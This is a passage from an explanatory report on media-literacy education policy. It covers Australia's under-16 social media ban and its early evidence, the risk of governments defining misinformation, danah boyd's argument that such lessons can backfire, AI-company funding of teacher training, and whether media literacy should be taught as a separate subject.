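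Livingstone also argues that nobody can learn to read what is "illegible". A pupil can't work out why an app showed her a video if the company doesn't disclose enough about its recommender algorithm. How much a lesson can achieve therefore depends partly on what platforms have to reveal.

The best reply is that a country can both teach children and regulate companies. Buckingham himself calls media education a complement to regulation. In Britain, regulation may even have crowded out teaching. Internet Matters' *Why media literacy?* says that politicians neglected media literacy during the long passage of the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The charity supports that regulation but doesn't expect it to remove every risk.

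Design duties are legal requirements on how companies build their services. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as harm to elections, and to offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. A single design change can affect every user, including adults who left school decades ago.

But much misinformation is legal, and the Online Safety Act does not regulate most of it. According to an LSE analysis, the British government recognised in its media-literacy strategy that changes to algorithms and feeds could reduce exposure to misinformation, but said only that it was "keen to see" platforms experiment. A regulator that told platforms to show less misinformation would need some way to define it, a problem that schools also face.

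### Australia's age limit and its imitators

Other governments have turned to age limits. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

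Australia's online-safety regulator reports that platforms restricted access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts, more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15 (eSafety, *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put its own total at just over 1.5 million by December 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). These figures are a poor guide to how many children left, since one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

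Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety (2026) is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. Three months after the law took effect, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, so about a fifth of account holders no longer had one. The share who used social media, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

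In a later study of older children, researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, and 105 of them had kept or created an account since the ban, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and use might have risen without the law. ABC News also mentions a study in which 85 per cent of participants aged 12 to 17 still used the restricted platforms, but the law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to have accounts.

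The regulator replies that a safety law can work even if not everyone obeys it. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, judges success by whether harm falls and social norms change. The government makes a similar point by comparing the age limit to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). In eSafety's data, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, an early sign of new norms. But parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 had become less aware of what their children were using.

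Australia is now trying to enforce the limit more strictly. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalties and giving the regulator more power to demand evidence (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*). In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the commissioner was preparing a case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The planned targets are Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In November the High Court heard challenges from a rights group and the discussion site Reddit, which both argue that the law restricts political communication.

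More than 20 countries had adopted or proposed restrictions by July 2026, and five had them in force, according to a count by the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. The rules differ a good deal:

- The United Arab Emirates announced a ban for under-15s in June, as Tusing (2026), in *UAE bans social media for under-15s*, reports.
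- Brazil requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to their parents' accounts.
- Canada's bill would ban under-16s but exempt platforms that can show they protect young users, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA.
- In Britain, Keir Starmer announced a ban for under-16s in June, shortly before Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister. The government was still planning restrictions in October.

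Perrino (2026) tracked these policies in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* and found that governments generally prefer requiring safer design to imposing full bans. Canada's exemption combines the two, since a company could avoid the ban by improving its service.

An age limit is a flawed remedy for misinformation because it reduces contact with true and false posts alike. Buckingham mentions early Australian research suggesting that children who lost their accounts see less political information. The published results from eSafety's evaluation don't show whether children now believe fewer false claims, and the law's main purpose was to protect their health.

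Age limits don't remove the need for lessons either, because pupils would still face the "cliff edge" at 16 that English campaigners fear. Nash (2026), in *Is banning under-16s from social media protection or exclusion?*, warns that a ban could leave teenagers "protected" but disempowered just as they gain the vote. Lundie (2026), in *Social media is not a poison*, worries that a total ban would make honest classroom conversations harder. A pupil may not want to tell her teacher about a video she wasn't supposed to see. Teachers could use saved posts or a simulated feed instead, but pupils would have less experience of their own to discuss.

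### Who decides what counts as misinformation

A government that requires lessons on misinformation gains some power to tell children which claims are false. Ministers have an interest in how pupils judge the government's record, and pupils can't easily leave the room. Russia is an extreme example. In March 2022, days after it invaded Ukraine, its education ministry broadcast a national lesson that presented the war as necessary. The ministry announced that the same lesson would teach children to tell truth from lies online.

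Democratic governments are unlikely to go that far, but their supporters may still see media literacy as a way to help their own side. The LabourList article places it "firmly inside" the Labour government's political project, and lists young men's move towards "hard right parties" among the worrying effects of divided information. A Conservative parent could reasonably ask whether the lessons are meant to change how her son votes. The article's proposal is much more neutral. It recommends that pupils ask who is making a claim, what the evidence is, what is missing and who benefits if they believe it.

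A school can use these questions to teach a method without telling pupils what to conclude. Suppose a government announces that it has built 50,000 homes, and an opposition politician calls the figure a lie.

| | Teaching a verdict | Teaching a method |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher tells pupils | The figure is right, and anyone who denies it is spreading misinformation | Find out where the figure comes from and what it includes |
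| What pupils do | Remember the answer | Read the official statistics and discover that 15,000 of the homes are unfinished |
| If the government is wrong | They repeat its mistake | They have a chance of finding the mistake |
| When they meet a new claim | They need another verdict | They can use the same steps |

Schools can't completely separate teaching pupils how to check claims from telling them which claims are true. A teacher who demonstrates a method needs examples, and she usually has to know which ones are true. If she sends pupils to a fact-checking site, she is vouching for that site. Pupils who follow even a general rule such as "trust official sources" will side with the government in every dispute, which is most dangerous where the state also controls the press.

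Schools should teach some conclusions too. A biology teacher who left pupils to decide for themselves whether vaccines cause autism would be failing them. But the conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism rests on a large body of research that other people can inspect, and it wouldn't change after an election.

The ministry could sensibly require the methods and leave the choice of examples to teachers, subject associations or an independent body. Finland already leaves most of this choice to teachers, and England's impartiality law sets some limits on how teachers may use such freedom. Publishing the examples would let parents see whether the false ones all come from one party. It is also worth checking whether the course ever includes a misleading claim by the government. If it doesn't, pupils may learn to see officials only as people who correct misinformation.

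### Whether lessons in doubt can backfire

danah boyd, an American technology researcher who writes her name in lower case, thinks even neutral methods can do harm. In a speech to teachers, boyd (2018), in *You think you want media literacy, do you?*, argued that media literacy asks people to doubt what they see. Many Americans already distrust the news media. A pupil from such a family who looks for flaws in a newspaper will find some, because every newspaper makes mistakes, and may conclude that journalists lie. She then needs somebody else to explain the world to her, and extremists are happy to do it.

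One of boyd's examples is an advertising campaign by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with the motto "question more". One advertisement asked how reliable the evidence was that humans affect the climate, and promised viewers a more balanced judgement. A teacher might use almost the same words to encourage critical thinking.

Another example is the white man who murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. By boyd's account, he looked up the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, on Wikipedia to understand the news coverage. He then searched for a phrase he found there and came to a racist website, whose ideas he gradually adopted. For boyd, this shows that investigating a story for oneself can lead to radicalisation.

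The case is horrifying, but it is weak evidence against teaching pupils to check sources. By this account, he questioned the news but not the website. Lateral reading would have prompted him to find out who ran the site, although he might not have cared if he already liked its message. We also can't infer from one murderer how lessons affect millions of pupils. Education researcher Ioanna Noula (2018) disputed boyd's conclusions in an LSE post, and boyd published a response to her critics.

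Her broader worry has more support. Several of the experiments on short interventions found that people came to distrust accurate information too, while the Bihar course caused very little such distrust. So whether lessons backfire seems to depend a good deal on how they are taught. A teacher who shows pupils twenty hoaxes and no reliable reports runs the risk boyd describes.

She also points out that many people who share a false post know it is false, or don't care, because they are showing which side they are on. Teaching them to check it would make little difference. This limits what any lesson on methods can achieve, though the limit doesn't apply to people who forward a fake cure because they believe in it.

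boyd doesn't want schools to give up. She suggests that pupils study how their own minds work, including confirmation bias and the way people fill gaps in a story. They could also compare how people with different world views interpret the same article, and learn to understand a view without adopting it. She calls these proposals "an educated guess" and cites no trial of them as lessons. In Bihar, a session that included confirmation bias left pupils no better at answering questions about it, so her alternative needs testing as much as the lessons she criticises.

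Her advice against relying on lessons that teach people "to assess sources" goes too far. The Stanford lesson on the malaria charity, for example, also gives pupils a reason to trust a good source.

### Lessons that AI companies pay for

AI companies have started paying for teacher training and lessons about their own technology. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million (partly in technical support), and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, so the funding comes to about $58 per teacher. The companies say they want teachers to help decide how schools use AI.

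Microsoft also promised schools, colleges and non-profits more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years. The stated aim of the programme, Microsoft Elevate, is to help people gain AI skills. In Britain, Google DeepMind and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, an educational charity, wrote lessons called Experience AI to help pupils understand how AI systems work. Google's charitable arm put $10 million into taking the lessons to other countries.

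Critics object that these companies gain if pupils grow up using their products. A teacher who trains on one chatbot will probably use it in class, and donated software can later become a paid subscription. In his post, Buckingham complains, without giving figures, that AI companies increasingly have "carte blanche to sell their wares in schools" while governments worry about social media.

A lesson can be good even if a company pays for it. Google's charitable arm paid for the Lincoln trial, and the lateral reading pupils learned there would help them catch errors in Google's own AI summaries. Companies also know their systems well, and a poor district may have no other way to train its teachers. The union has a say in the American academy's teaching and can answer to its members for it.

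A company's influence is more likely to show in what a course leaves out. A company could willingly fund a lesson on writing better prompts and checking the answers, but it has less reason to fund one on whether a school should buy its chatbot or how much it earns from the data it collects. Such omissions would be source bias, even if every sentence in the materials were accurate.

Short campaigns are another weakness of company programmes. In a 2018 talk described in Information Literacy's *Livingstone on media literacy* (2018), Livingstone criticised one-off efforts by companies and agencies that wanted to show they were "on board". She wanted investment in teacher training instead of "branded messaging", and judged programmes by what people learn, not by how many they reach, which is what the academy's target of 400,000 teachers measures.

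Governments could use technology companies' money to fund media-literacy teaching without giving the companies a say in its content. In 2025 a House of Lords committee proposed a levy on technology companies to pay for independent media-literacy work in Britain. If a school uses a company's course, the teacher can put the same question to three rival chatbots and let pupils compare the mistakes. That costs very little and makes the lesson less likely to promote the company's products.

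### A separate subject or part of every subject

Buckingham would give media education much more room than England plans to. He points out that the Francis review mentioned citizenship 71 times and Media Studies only once, although British schools have offered Media Studies since the early 1970s. He calls citizenship a "grab-bag" for topics that don't fit elsewhere, often taught by non-specialists, and says only two British universities train teachers for it. He would make room for Media Studies and rethink English, so that pupils study fiction, images and popular culture as well as false news. The blogger brokenbottleboy would rather make Media Studies compulsory than ban social media (*Making Media Studies compulsory would be far more effective*).

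The main attraction of a separate subject is that it has its own teachers and a fixed place in the timetable. Its main drawback is that it takes time from other subjects. One hour a week is 4 per cent of a 25-hour school week. England would also need thousands of new specialists. According to Livingstone, Media Studies made up 8 per cent of GCSE entries in England in 2016, so few schools could expand an existing department to teach everyone.

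Supporters of teaching media literacy across subjects say it needs no new slot in the timetable and that judging a claim requires knowledge of its subject. If six subjects each gave it two hours a year, pupils would get twelve hours, twice as much as in Bihar. But Livingstone doubts that critical thinking happens across the English curriculum, and the twelve hours could easily go untaught if each department assumes another is covering them.

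A mixed arrangement seems more practical for most countries. One subject would introduce the methods and vocabulary, including the two meanings of "bias", and teachers of other subjects would each set a few specified tasks to practise them. A school could then tell which teachers had not set their tasks.

Exams raise a similar trade-off. Schools protect time for examined subjects, which makes them harder to squeeze out of the timetable. But exams favour questions with settled answers, and pupils might memorise a definition of lateral reading without learning to check a claim against other sources. If an exam asked which political claims were misinformation, the exam board would also have to decide which ones were. A better question would give pupils several unfamiliar sources on one claim and award marks for how they investigated it and what they concluded. Teachers could assess younger pupils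 with the same kind of task, without a formal exam.

Neither arrangement ensures that teaching keeps up with technology. England's 2014 curriculum will be fourteen years old when the next one replaces it. Parent Zone's *The House of Lords report on media literacy* predicts that wearable devices and AI agents that are always on will replace smartphones and make media literacy harder to teach. Supporters of a separate subject expect its specialists to keep up with such changes. Supporters of teaching media literacy across subjects can point to Finland, where teachers in every subject are free to use current examples.

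It would help to separate lessons that last from those that date quickly. LabourList's four questions don't mention any technology, and a teacher could have used them on a newspaper in 1926. The binding curriculum could contain methods like these, together with the basic idea that software learns from data and chooses what people see. Advice on spotting the latest deepfakes belongs in a supplement that is revised every year. Ministers should probably not write the revisions, because they could use them to tell pupils what to conclude as well as how to check claims.
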